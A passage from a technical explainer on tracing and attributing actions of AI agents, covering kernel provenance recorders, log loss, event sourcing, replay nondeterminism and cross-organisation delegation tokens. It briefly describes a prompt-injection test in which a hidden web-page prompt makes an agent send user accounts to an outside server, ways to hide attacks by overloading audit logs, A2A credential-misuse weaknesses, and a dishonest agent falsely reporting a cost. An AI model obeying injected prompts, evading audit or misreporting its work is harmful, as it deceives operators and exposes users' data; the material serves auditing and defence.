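For the stock error, AgentSight could match a script in the model's response to the process that ran it and the connection that followed. The connection event doesn't include the quantity, so the number 40 might appear only in the model's text, which is evidence of the requested quantity but not of the value the database stored.

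Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on an attack. An agent was told to build a program whose documentation led to a web page with a hidden prompt that made the agent send a file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified the attack. In another test, with six coding agents, the trace showed delays caused by agents competing for locks on the same files. Both tests are demonstrations, and the paper doesn't count missed or mistaken matches. The paper's claim that the three signals definitively establish causal relationships is too strong, because if two sub-agents ran within one process and mentioned the same file within half a second, all three signals could fit either of them.

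AgentSight added little measured overhead when Zheng and colleagues ran the coding agent Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with and without it. Exploring a code repository took 132.33 seconds with AgentSight and 127.98 without (3.4% longer), writing code took 23.64 and 22.54 (4.9%), and compiling took 92.72 and 92.40 (0.4%). The paper's figure of under 3% is the average of these three percentages. The paper reports no spread between runs, and a model's response time can easily vary by a second, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

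Cui and colleagues measured 0.2% to 3.5% for Agent-Warden on a synthetic burst of process and file operations. Neither team reported log loss, the share of events missing from the record.

### The benchmark by Houssel and colleagues

Houssel and colleagues measured both overhead and log loss. They first recorded a single type of event at a time on a 24-core machine. Hooks at the kernel's security checks increased CPU time by 7.27% to 12.99% when they recorded each new file, and by 1.13% to 2.10% when they recorded each new process. These figures include the time spent checking whether the operation succeeded. Without this check, the provenance graph could attribute a change to an agent when the kernel had refused it.

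Restricting capture to one container, an isolated group of processes, reduced the overhead. When two identical containers were running and only one was of interest, a hook that fired only for that container added 0.45% overhead on process work, compared with 1.66% for recording both and discarding the other container's records later.

They then tested five complete, open-source provenance systems on virtual machines, with each system at its default settings. The workloads were:

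- network: 50,000 web connections to a local server
- files: 50,000 files of 512 KB each, written by the benchmark program Postmark
- processes: 50,000 runs of a trivial command, one after another

Overhead was the increase in CPU time compared with running the same workload without recording, averaged over ten runs after ten warm-up runs. Log loss was measured by choosing, for each workload, one type of event whose true number was known, such as the 50,000 process creations, and counting how many of those events reached the log.

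| System | Added CPU time | Events lost | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| eAudit | 12% on files, 5.9% on network | None in any workload | A stream of system calls, no graph |
| CamFlow | 45% on files, 55% on network | 95–96% on files and network, none on processes | Graph |
| SPADE | 13.4% on processes | 91–99% | Graph |

The other two systems, ProvBPF and ConProv, also build graphs and lost most of their events. ConProv lost more than 97%, even though it monitors only nine points in the kernel (eAudit monitors 81 system calls). No system built a graph and kept every event with low overhead.

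eAudit avoids loss largely through the way it passes records along. Handing each record to the logging program separately takes about 3.7 microseconds, according to Sekar and colleagues, which is too slow for a machine that makes millions of system calls a second. In eAudit, each processor core gathers 100 records and places them in a shared buffer as one message, and the logging program wakes once every eight messages. This reduces the average cost to about 0.01 microseconds per call. Somebody still has to build the graph from the stream, but that can happen later or on another machine, where a delay causes no loss.

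The systems in the table aren't directly comparable, because each one monitors a different set of events. The loss figures also cover only one type of event per workload. But CamFlow missed about 48,000 of 50,000 new files, so it can't support attribution under that load.

### CamFlow's lower figure from 2017

Pasquier and colleagues reported a much lower overhead for CamFlow in 2017. Full recording increased Postmark's running time by 11%, from 71 to 79 seconds, while selective recording increased it by 6%. The highest overhead in their wider tests was 22%, for one operation on the Redis database.

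Pasquier and colleagues timed how long the benchmark took to finish, while Houssel and colleagues measured CPU time. These measures can differ because, on a machine with several cores, the logging program can run alongside the benchmark and use a lot of CPU time without delaying it much. The 2017 test ran directly on a laptop-class processor with files from 4 KB to 1 MB, while the 2026 test ran in a virtual machine with 512 KB files.

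Pasquier and colleagues didn't count lost events, and they put demonstrating completeness outside the scope of their paper. Sekar and colleagues later ran Postmark with CamFlow and found that elapsed time increased by roughly the 11% reported in 2017, but that CamFlow was dropping most events, about 66% in their loss test. CamFlow captured everything only after they had slowed Postmark by a factor of 16. It is unknown whether the 2017 run also lost events, so the 11% can't be taken as the slowdown from capturing a complete record.

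### Why log loss matters more than speed

Finding out who caused the unwanted order depends on a chain of records. Four links connect the stock agent to the order: the agent made the edit, the edit produced the 40, the purchase used the 40, and the purchase produced the order. If each link survives independently with probability 0.95, the whole chain survives with probability

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

Nearly one investigation in five would then fail to connect the agent to the order, even though the log holds 95% of events. If only 5% of events survive, roughly CamFlow's rate on the network workload, the probability of connecting them falls to about 1 in 160,000.

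Real losses probably aren't independent. A full buffer drops neighbouring events together, so some chains disappear entirely while others survive intact, and the odds for a given chain may be better than the product. But buffers fill when a machine is busiest, which may be when several agents are making changes at once. Sekar and colleagues warn that an intruder could also create a heavy load on purpose to hide an attack. *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) found that existing audit systems fail to log the vast majority of attack events because they log too slowly.

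A missing event can also make the wrong person appear responsible. If the log loses the stock agent's edit but keeps the employee's change of location, the employee appears to be the only one who changed the record before the purchase. A slow recorder, by contrast, causes delays that the operator can see and reduce with faster hardware.

Sampling causes the same problem by design. The stock error spans two runs, so software that kept one run in ten, choosing each independently, would keep both only one time in a hundred. Sampling works well for estimating average response times but poorly for explaining a particular order.

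### Storage

A complete record can be very large. In Sekar and colleagues' tests, three minutes of the Postmark benchmark produced 9 GB of logs with the monitoring tool sysdig, 26 GB with Linux's built-in audit system and 41 GB with CamFlow. Even at a tenth of sysdig's rate, a single machine would produce over 400 GB a day. A company that counted its stock every three months and kept the logs from one count to the next would need about 36 TB per machine.

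Compact encoding considerably reduces the storage that records need. On the Postmark benchmark, eAudit uses an average of 17 bytes per system call, compared with 175 for sysdig and 850 for the Linux audit system, to record the same information. It saves space through techniques such as giving each event type a one-byte code and shortening timestamps. CamFlow's users have compressed its graphs to 8% of their original size.

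Another option is to record less. CamFlow can ignore chosen types of event or follow only chosen files. In a small test that fetched one web page, leaving out directories and permission checks reduced its output by 20%. Pasquier and colleagues warn that filtering makes the provenance record incomplete and that the right filter depends on the question. Repairing the stock error takes both a backward query, which requires every flow into the data, and a forward query, which requires every flow out of it. Because the operator can't know in advance which stock record will turn out to be wrong, dropping irrelevant types of event is safer than following only selected records.

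### Costs in production

Few, if any, measurements of the overhead of tracing agents in live deployments seem to be public. The figures for AgentSight, Agent-Warden, CamFlow and eAudit all come from test machines. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) reports negligible added delay from tracing model and tool calls, but XPerf is a benchmarking tool that records runs to replay them as test loads. None of these figures includes the overhead of hashing log entries or keeping old values for recovery.

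The kernel benchmarks may overstate how many events would be lost when recording an agent. Postmark makes system calls as fast as it can, while an agent spends much of its time waiting for a model. Sekar and colleagues found that sysdig lost over 95% of events in their most intense test but almost none during a Linux kernel compilation, which is mostly computation. But Tracee and Tetragon lost a significant share even during compilation, which is ordinary work for a coding agent.

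An operator can measure what share of agents' edits the log captures by adapting the method of Houssel and colleagues. The operator has the agents make a known number of test edits during the busiest hour, then counts how many appear in the log.

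## How an event log rebuilds and replays a run

Tools that monitor an agent from outside can miss some of its changes. Event sourcing avoids this problem for data that the operator controls. Software appends each change to an event log, then computes the current data from the log, so a change can't affect the data unless it has been logged.

Fowler (2005), in *Event Sourcing*, described the pattern for business software and gave version control and accounting as familiar examples. An account balance, for instance, is the result of all the entries in the account. If Sₙ₋₁ is the state before event number n, and eₙ is that event, then

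Sₙ = apply(Sₙ₋₁, eₙ).

The `apply` function is ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same inputs. Starting from an empty state S₀ and applying the events in order produces the current state. Stopping after an earlier event produces the state at that point.

### The stock record, event by event

In an event-sourced warehouse system, the log for the stock error might contain five events, ending with a correction made after somebody checked the shelf.

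| n | Event eₙ | Author | State Sₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Count entered: 400 units in Bay 2 | Warehouse clerk | 400, Bay 2 |
| 2 | Quantity changed from 400 to 40 | Stock agent | 40, Bay 2 |
| 3 | Location changed from Bay 2 to Bay 7 | Employee | 40, Bay 7 |
| 4 | Order placed for 360 units | Purchasing agent | 40, Bay 7, 360 on order |
| 5 | Quantity changed from 40 to 400 | Warehouse clerk | 400, Bay 7, 360 on order |

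Event 5 restores the quantity without removing event 2. Microsoft's *Event sourcing*, a guide for software architects, advises developers never to alter a stored event and to undo a change only by adding a new event. The log therefore still shows who wrote 40, and that the record held 40 when the purchasing agent read it. A database that kept only current values would show 400 units in Bay 7 and the order, but not why the order was placed.

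Developers can record a change as a new value or as a difference. Fowler contrasts setting an account to $110 with adding $10 to it. An operator can reverse the addition by subtracting $10. To undo setting the account to $110, the operator needs the old balance, either stored in the event or recovered by replaying earlier events.

The choice matters most when later changes build on a mistake. Suppose someone sells five units after event 2. If the new event is "5 sold", the quantity becomes 35, and adding back the missing 360 gives 395. If the event is "quantity set to 35", nobody can tell from the log whether five units left the shelf or someone counted 35. (Removing event 2 together with everything that followed from it takes more than this arithmetic.)

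### Commands, projections and snapshots

A command is a request that software can refuse, while an event records something that has already happened. In Microsoft's example of a conference booking system, when a command to reserve two seats arrives, a program called a command handler calculates how many seats remain from the bookings and cancellations in the log. If the reservation succeeds, a new event is added. In the stock system, the stock agent would send a command to set the quantity to 40, and the handler could refuse any drop of more than half that wasn't supported by a physical count. Replay applies events and ignores commands, so a stricter rule introduced later doesn't change what the record contained in the past. Refused commands change nothing but are still worth logging, because a series of refused edits may be the first sign of a faulty agent.

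A projection is data computed from the log, and one log can feed several, such as a stock table and a list of open orders. Replaying the log for every query would be slow, so software usually stores copies of its projections and updates them as events arrive. These copies lag slightly behind the log. Microsoft warns that an event reducing an item's stock can arrive while somebody is ordering it, and the system must then reconcile the two. The purchasing agent could also act on an outdated quantity. If the software logs each read with the number of the last event applied to the copy, such as "stock record as of event 3", an investigator can rebuild what the agent saw. The same number identifies which version of the record a "used" link in a provenance graph refers to.

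A snapshot is a saved state Sₖ. To reach Sₙ, software loads the snapshot and applies only events k + 1 to n. Fowler describes a system that starts each working day from an overnight snapshot and, after a crash, replays the events since that snapshot. A snapshot depends on the code that produced it, so if developers fix a bug in apply, they have to discard the affected snapshots and rebuild them from a point before the bug took effect.

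When developers change the format of an event, their code must still be able to read the old events. Microsoft says they can write handlers that accept every version, write a separate handler for each version, or rewrite the old events. Rewriting is the worst option for attribution, because it alters the evidence and breaks any hash chain over it. Microsoft also warns that event sourcing isn't worth its complexity for most systems, and that moving to it or away from it is expensive. A company might reasonably use event sourcing only for the records that its agents can change.

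### Ordering events from several writers

The formula requires the events in order, which is harder to establish when several agents and people write at once. Suppose the stock agent and the employee both load the record after event 1, and each tries to append event 2. Microsoft describes a store that rejects an event if the record already has one with that number, so the slower writer must reload it and try again.

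AWS's *Event sourcing pattern* suggests version numbers or timestamps. Timestamps from different machines can put events in the wrong order. If the stock agent's clock runs a few minutes fast, the log may date the agent's edit after the purchase that relied on it.

A single sequencer, a program that receives every event and gives it the next number, avoids this problem by making the order unambiguous. However, every write has to pass through the sequencer, and readers can wrongly infer from the numbering that one event influenced the next. Events 2 and 3 are consecutive in the log whether or not the employee had seen the stock agent's edit.

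Logical clocks, which Leslie Lamport introduced in 1978, replace the time of day with counters. In a later version, the vector clock, each writer keeps a list with one counter for every writer. It raises its own counter with each event and attaches the whole list to that event. When it reads someone else's event, it keeps the larger value of each counter from the two lists. Event a comes before event b if no counter in a's list is larger than the same counter in b's list and at least one is smaller. If each list has a counter that is larger than the other's, the events are concurrent, which means that neither writer had seen the other's event when it recorded its own.

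With counters for the stock agent, the employee and the purchasing agent, in that order, the stock error looks like this:

```
stock agent's edit                        (1, 0, 0)
employee's move, without seeing the edit  (0, 1, 0)   concurrent with the edit
employee's move, after seeing the edit    (1, 1, 0)   later than the edit
purchase, after reading both changes      (1, 1, 1)   later than both
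```

Vector clocks can rule out causes but can't confirm them. The purchase comes after both changes, so the employee's move remains a possible cause even though it had no effect on the purchase. The database must also store the counters with the record. Otherwise, the purchasing agent never receives them, and the chain breaks at the database, just as it does with a trace identifier.

Some concurrent events need no ordering, because applying them in either order gives the same result. This is true of a change of quantity and a change of location, and of two events that record differences in quantity, such as "360 removed" and "5 sold". When two events each set the quantity to a new value, the result depends on their order, so a fixed rule or a person has to choose between them.

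### ESAA, OpenHands and L3M

Several agent systems already use event logs, though they differ in what the log can rebuild. *ESAA* (Dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a system for software projects in which agents cannot write to files or the log. An agent returns a proposed change in a fixed format. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, checks the proposal against the rules for that type of task, logs and applies it, and recomputes the project's task list. A separate command rebuilds the list from the log and compares its hash with the stored hash.

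In the larger of two tests, four agents built a clinical dashboard, finishing 31 of 50 tasks and producing 86 events in about 15 hours. The hashes matched, but they cover the task list rather than the code, and the log for this test left out the events that record file changes. An operator could use the log to see which agent completed a task, but not to rebuild or reverse that agent's edits. The log also contains only 30 completion events for the 31 finished tasks, perhaps because one task was already finished when the log began. The orchestrator rejected nothing in either test, so neither shows whether its checks would stop a bad change. The paper leaves resolving concurrent edits to the same file for future work.

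OpenHands, an open-source toolkit for coding agents, saves each message, tool call and result as a separate file. After a crash, it loads the saved settings, replays the events and looks for tool calls that have no result. Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues measured how long this takes in *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2026) by passing 39,870 events from 433 coding conversations through the storage code. The median write took 0.20 milliseconds, whereas a model call typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. Recovery took a median of 7.4 milliseconds. For the longest conversation, of 358 events, the paper's text gives a recovery time under 20 milliseconds, but the results table gives 32.1 milliseconds, and 18.9 for the replay alone. Either delay is too short to matter. The log has much less overhead than kernel recording because it held an average of about 92 events per conversation instead of millions.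 It restores the conversation but not the outside systems that the agent has changed.

L3M is an agent runtime from Amazon in which each agent has its own log, written by a single sequencer (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026). The runtime uses one function to compute the model's input from the log. Replaying a run, resuming it, rewinding it and forking it into a second agent all apply this function to different stretches of the same events. Rewinding appends a marker that makes the function skip everything after the chosen turn, without deleting any events, and the runtime restores the agent's earlier files from saved copies. The runtime can't undo a web request or anything else that has left the machine. Because each agent has a separate log, the sequencer alone doesn't establish whether the stock agent's edit came before the purchasing agent's read.

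### ActiveGraph

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an open-source runtime that keeps everything about a run in one log, including the goal, the rules, the tool calls and whatever the agents produce. The runtime uses this log to compute a graph of objects, such as companies and documents, and the links between them. Pieces of code called behaviours run when a change to the graph matches their pattern. A behaviour may call a model or a tool, and it appends its results to the log. Those results may trigger other behaviours, so the system needs no central script.

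Each event has an identifier, a type, a payload with the content, the actor that produced it, a timestamp and an optional `caused_by` pointer to the event that triggered it. In Nakajima's demonstration, event 2 is the user's goal. Event 4 creates a company object and points to event 2, and event 7 is a request to a model for research questions about that company and points to event 4. A reader can follow the pointers backwards from a late result to the original goal.

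The runtime's own code starts each behaviour, so the pointer is one of the few causal links that an investigator can establish from the log alone. But it identifies only the event that triggered the behaviour. Suppose the reorder behaviour ran whenever someone updated a product's location. The order's pointer would lead to the employee's move to Bay 7, even though the stock agent supplied the number 40. To find the stock agent, an investigator would have to open the request to the model, notice the 40 and look up which event had set it.

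#### Stored responses

ActiveGraph replays a run using the model responses stored in its log. When a behaviour calls a model, the runtime hashes the whole request, including the messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format, and stores the response with that hash as its key. During a replay, the same request produces the same hash, so the runtime returns the stored response without calling the model. For a tool call, the key combines the tool's name with a hash of its arguments.

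The key for a tool contains no time, so if the purchasing agent read the stock record once before event 2 and once after it, both reads would have the same key but different answers, 400 and 40. Nakajima doesn't explain how a replay would tell the two reads apart.

The surrounding code also has to be predictable. Behaviours may read the clock, generate random numbers and contact other systems only through the runtime. Nothing enforces this rule when a behaviour first runs, so a violation is detected only when a later replay fails to match.

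#### Strict and permissive replay

In strict mode, ActiveGraph runs the behaviours again, compares each new event with the recorded one and raises an error at the first difference. A strict replay without errors proves that the code around the model does the same thing when the model gives the same answers. This is narrower than Nakajima's claim that such a replay proves the run is reproducible.

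Permissive mode is the default when someone loads a run. It re-emits the recorded events and reuses every stored response whose hash matches. If a developer has edited a prompt, the hash no longer matches, so the runtime calls the model again and adds the answer to the new run. A permissive replay can therefore become partly live by accident, so an investigator who wants to know what happened should use strict mode.

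#### Forks and the 671-event demonstration

A fork copies a run's events up to a chosen point and continues from there with its own log. The runtime serves the shared part from stored responses, so changing one setting at step 150 of a 200-step run costs only the steps from 150 onwards. A structural comparison then lists the objects, links and edits that differ between the two runs. An operator could fork the stock run just before event 2, leave out the stock agent's edit and see whether an order still appears. (Investigators also use such counterfactual runs to assign blame.)

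Nakajima's demonstration researches three companies for an investor and writes a memo on each. It produced 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and the resulting graph had 93 objects and 76 links. A reader can trace a claim about a company's revenue to the document it came from and the model call that extracted it. But every model and tool response was recorded in advance, so no live model took part. Two runs gave byte-identical logs, as expected with fixed responses.

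The demonstration therefore tests little beyond the bookkeeping. Nakajima neither measured nor claims a gain in task performance. The runtime has no snapshots, so it would have to replay a million-event log in full. Nakajima also leaves open how to order events when several writers share a graph.

### Replay and re-execution

A replay of the purchase would show that the model received the number 40 and requested 360 units. It couldn't show whether the model would do so again, because a replay doesn't run the model. Testing that requires re-execution, which can give a different result even if the prompt is identical.

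The most familiar reason is sampling. A model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives each candidate token i a score zᵢ, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

T is the temperature, and a lower value favours the highest-scoring token more strongly. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next steps, treating each as one token for simplicity.

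| Next step | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.637 | 0.869 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.202 | 0.087 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.142 | 0.043 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.019 | 0.001 |

At T = 1, the agent would escalate about one in five of the cases it would usually look up first. Its choice determines what it learns next, so the two runs can differ more with every step.

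#### Variation at temperature zero

At a temperature of 0, software always picks the highest-scoring token. Some models don't allow this setting. TMS Software's *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model* quotes an Anthropic notice that Sonnet 5 rejects any temperature other than the default. Even where the setting is available, it doesn't guarantee identical output.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

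Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies changing batch sizes as the main reason that nearly all model services give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0. The lab asked one model 1,000 times to describe Richard Feynman and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

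This consistency makes the server slower. In the lab's speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, or about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of about 34% for a similar mode in SGLang, an open-source model server. The hardware has to stay the same too, since *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the graphics processors also changed the answers.

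Server caching is another source of variation, and agents are especially exposed to it. Each of an agent's requests repeats the whole conversation so far, so servers save time by reusing their intermediate results for the repeated part. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on 80 multi-step tool-use tasks at temperature 0, with only one request at a time so that batching couldn't interfere. Repeated runs matched token for token when reuse was switched off. Switching it on changed one 7-billion-parameter model's output in 37.4% of tasks, or 82.5% when the model's weights were compressed to four bits. On single-turn mathematics problems, the differences made some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, but had no detectable effect on overall accuracy.

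A log with the full prompt, the settings and the random seed can still lack something that shaped the output, because the server's saved results influence the answer but aren't part of the request. Some logs also lack the full prompt. L3M, for example, adds short model-specific notes to each request and doesn't store them. These gaps don't affect a replay, because the log already contains the answer.

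An agent may act differently each time it runs, which weakens any conclusion from a single re-execution. If an operator forks the stock run with the correct quantity of 400 in the record and no order appears, the cause could be the correction or chance. Several forks give better evidence, especially alongside unchanged control forks, which show how often the order appears anyway. The purchasing agent would probably vary little because its reorder rule is simple arithmetic, but an agent that has to judge whether a customer deserves a refund may vary much more.

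The operator also has to keep the agent's environment fixed because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, a seed can't stop a database row from changing. The operator can reuse recorded tool results until the fork diverges from the original run. After that, the agent may ask for data that nobody recorded, which a live or simulated tool has to supply.

### Payments and emails during a replay

If a replay sent the order again, the company would receive another 360 units and another bill for $7,200. Fowler's solution is a gateway, software that handles all traffic with an outside system. During a replay, it holds back outgoing messages. It also answers queries with the responses it saved the first time, because the outside data may have changed. For example, if an event used the exchange rate on 5 December, a replay on 20 December must use that same rate.

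The stock order is both a message and a query, because it changes the supplier's system and returns a confirmation. During replay, the gateway must hold back the order but still return the original confirmation, or later steps that need the supplier's order number will fail.

ActiveGraph's stored tool responses serve the same purpose as long as the hashes match. But suppose a developer edits the prompt and replays the run in permissive mode, and the model now generates an order for 350 units instead of 360. The new arguments have no stored response, so if the runtime handles tools as it handles models, it will place a real order. Replacing the ordering tool with a simulated one before experimenting with old runs would prevent this.

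A crash is harder to handle because the log may not show whether an outside action happened. If the purchasing agent's machine fails after the supplier receives the order but before the log receives the confirmation, the log contains a request without a result, just as it would if the order had never been sent. L3M records each action before starting it, so the log is certain to contain the request. However, Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that the runtime can't guarantee that an outside action happens exactly once.

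On restart, the software could check whether the supplier has the order, or send it again with the same idempotency key, a unique number that lets the supplier recognise and ignore a duplicate. Both methods depend on the supplier's system supporting them, and if a duplicate order goes through, compensation is the only remedy. Fowler also suggests holding messages to outside systems until they are due. If the company sent its orders at the end of each day, a stock correction made that afternoon would stop this order before it was sent.

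### Changes made outside the log

The log controls only the state that software computes from it, not the supplier's database, the carrier's booking or what is on the shelf in Bay 7.

Changes inside the company can also bypass the log. Suppose the stock agent ran a script that wrote 40 directly into the stored stock table. The purchasing agent would read 40 and order 360 units, but every replay of the log would give 400, and the order would seem to have no cause. The next rebuild of the table would replace the 40 with 400, accidentally correcting the record and destroying the evidence of the error.

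An operator can detect such a change by rebuilding the table separately and comparing it with the live one before overwriting anything. ESAA's hash check does this for its task list. As with a proxy, the operator can prevent such changes by giving write access only to the program that applies events. Fowler treats the guarantee that every change starts with an event as the key to the pattern, since the pattern's benefits follow from it.

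### Erasing personal data

Append-only storage conflicts with laws that let people have their data deleted. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions such as data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or handle a legal claim. Agents' logs can easily accumulate personal data because they hold prompts, emails and tool results. In the stock example, the supplier's confirmation might include a salesperson's name and phone number, and the author field of event 3 identifies an employee. Adding an event that marks the phone number as deleted would leave it readable in the original entry. Removing the original entry would break a hash chain and might make later states impossible to compute.

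The usual solution is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key and keep the keys outside the log. To erase someone's data, the company destroys that person's key. Nobody can then read the encrypted data, but it stays in the log unchanged, so a hash chain computed over the encrypted form still verifies.

For this to work, the company has to destroy every copy of the key, including those in backups. It also has to clean or rebuild any projections, snapshots and provenance graphs that contain the same data in readable form. A single prompt can mention several people, so separate keys help only if the software finds and separates each person's details before storing the prompt. Even then, encrypted data without a key may not legally count as erased, since someone might break the encryption later.

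Destroying a key also damages replay. If a stored model response contained the person's details, replay can no longer read it from the log. A strict replay would stop there, while a runtime that treated the unreadable response as missing would call the model again.

If the company erases the employee's identity from event 3, it can still compute that the goods moved to Bay 7, but it can't establish who changed the record. It can reduce this loss by recording a staff number as the author and keeping names in a separate table. After the company deletes the name, an investigator could still tell that the same person made two changes, but not who that person was.

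## How records work when agents belong to different organisations

A company can log every write, read and model call in its own systems, but the stock error reaches another company's systems when the purchasing agent sends the order. The two companies then hold separate records of the same transaction, and each may have a financial reason to doubt the other's.

### What the buyer and the supplier can see

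| Step | In the buyer's records | In the supplier's records |
|---|---|---|
| The stock agent writes 40 | The edit, its author and the old value | Nothing |
| The purchasing agent reads 40 and decides to order | The read, the prompt and the response | Nothing |
| The order goes out | The request for 360 units | The same request and the login behind it |
| The supplier's agent accepts | A confirmation | The prompt, the response and the new order |
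| The supplier's agent books a carrier | Nothing, unless the confirmation mentions it | The booking and the $150 charge |

The supplier's records would look exactly the same if the buyer's stock really had fallen to 40.

*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a company's agent renews a cloud service. The provider sees a request from a known account and the effect on its own system. It can't see the employee's instruction, the limits on the agent, or whether something the agent read along the way changed the task. The company could hand over its log, but the provider would be relying on the party whose claim it wants to check.

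The two sides also need different evidence. If the buyer refuses to pay, the supplier has to show that the purchasing agent had authority to place the order. If the buyer disputes the $150, it needs to know when the supplier's agent booked the carrier.

### OAuth and the actor claim

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a person or company give software limited access to an account without sharing a password. An authorisation server issues the software an access token, which carries a set of permissions called scopes and usually expires. The software attaches the token to each request, and the service checks it.

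Suppose the purchasing agent hands the order to a sub-agent that deals with suppliers, and the sub-agent presents a token with the scope `orders.create`. The supplier can confirm that the token is genuine and permits orders, but not that the purchasing manager set a reorder rule or that another agent chose the quantity, because the token authenticates only the last hop. Surapani and colleagues point out that context can shrink at every step, because each agent may pass on only a summary of its task. In their account, a tool can eventually receive a credential that identifies a running program but not the person it acts for. An ordinary scope also omits the purpose of the task and any limit on the number of calls.

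Token exchange, an extension to OAuth, can preserve the chain. An agent trades the token it received for a new one, and the authorisation server can add an actor claim, `act`, that names whoever is now acting. Actor claims can be nested:

```
{
  "sub": "purchasing_manager",
  "aud": "supplier_orders",
  "scope": "orders.create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "supplier_subagent",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing_agent" }
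  }
}
```

The first `sub` identifies the person whose authority the agents are using. The outer `act` identifies the current actor, and the inner `act` identifies the agent that acted before it. Under the standard, a service decides whether to grant access based on the person and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as background information.

Token exchange can record the original chain in nested actor claims, so Prakash's (2026) argument in *AIP* that it leaves no such record is too strong. But the authorisation server may also issue a token with no actor claim, which lets the agent act as the manager. The supplier's log would then attribute the order to a human who never saw it.

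Even a full chain of actor claims is only the authorisation server's record, because the agents sign nothing. The supplier has to trust the buyer's server, or both companies have to set up a shared arrangement in advance. The chain can also break where a hop uses a login method other than OAuth, such as cookies or API keys. Sweeney, an engineer commenting on a proposed standard, asked for guidance on joining delegation chains across such hops.

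Some large companies would still rather extend OAuth than replace it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying existing standards to agents without defining new protocols. Its authors include staff of OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business AWS and the identity company Okta.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash takes the opposite approach with the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), in which every party that passes on authority signs its own part of the record. A token starts with one block, and each agent that delegates work appends another. For the stock order, with an invented budget of $8,000, the token might contain:

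```
Block 0   signature: purchasing manager's system
          may order stock, up to $8,000, at most 2 delegations,
          expires in 30 minutes

Block 1   signature: purchasing agent
          passes to: supplier sub-agent
          may order from this supplier, up to $7,200
          reason: "restock to 400"

Block 2   signature: supplier sub-agent
          completed, cost $7,200, hash of the confirmation
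```

A delegation block can narrow the permissions above it but not widen them. If the purchasing agent had written $9,000 in block 1, the token would fail verification. The supplier can check every signature with public keys, without contacting the buyer's authorisation server.

Prakash found that each delegation added only 340 to 380 bytes, and that checking a token with five delegations took under a millisecond. In ten runs in which one agent delegated to another, both using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP took an average of 2.35 milliseconds out of 2,749, or 0.086%. Everything except the model calls ran on a single machine, so the figures don't include network delays between companies.

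AIP also rejected all 600 attempts in a security test, 100 for each of six attacks. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the attacks but have no rules against the other two, which were delegating more often than the token allowed and leaving the reason blank. The test therefore shows that AIP enforces its own rules, but it gives little evidence of how much those rules help an investigator. A verifier rejects a blank reason but would accept one as uninformative as "task".

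The budget limits each token separately, and the verifier doesn't add up spending. If the purchasing agent lost its context and ordered 360 units a second time under a new token, both orders would pass verification. The completion block is the executing agent's own report unless somebody else countersigns it, so a dishonest agent could enter a false cost.

AIP would have approved the unwanted order, because the manager had granted the authority, the amount was within budget and every signature was valid. The stock agent isn't in the token, because it delegated nothing. The supplier can use the chain to show that it was entitled to accept the order, but the buyer still needs its own provenance graph to find the cause.

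### What MCP and A2A leave out

Agents typically communicate through two open protocols. One of them, MCP, connects models to tools and supports OAuth between an agent and a tool server. The server can therefore authenticate its caller, but the OAuth token doesn't have to identify who delegated the work.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 and the Linux Foundation now governs, connects agents that may belong to different companies. Its central principle is opaque execution, which means that an agent's reasoning, memory and tools stay hidden from the agents it works with. An agent publishes a card that lists its skills, accepts a task and returns status updates and results. Companies want opaque execution because it protects trade secrets, but it also prevents a buyer from seeing how a supplier's agent handled an order.

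*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) analyses version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification and identifies eleven weaknesses that an attacker could exploit without breaking any of its rules. Several affect attribution. A2A establishes identity separately for each connection and doesn't carry it to the next, and the protocol has no field for the chain of delegation.

Suppose the supplier's agent passes the delivery to a carrier's agent, which needs access to the buyer's warehouse calendar. The supplier's agent forwards the access request to the buyer, but nothing in the request shows that it came from the carrier. The buyer might grant access believing the supplier needs it, and the supplier's agent could keep the credential for later use. Lotfi and colleagues reproduced this type of weakness in a machine-checked model, and it disappeared when they added a verifiable record of the request's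 originator and the chain of agents that passed it on.

The record of the conversation is also vulnerable, because A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier but doesn't tie that identifier to the client that created it. Another customer who learned the identifier could add a task to the buyer's conversation, and the supplier's agent would treat both customers' messages as one history. An investigator who read that history could attribute the other customer's instruction to the buyer.

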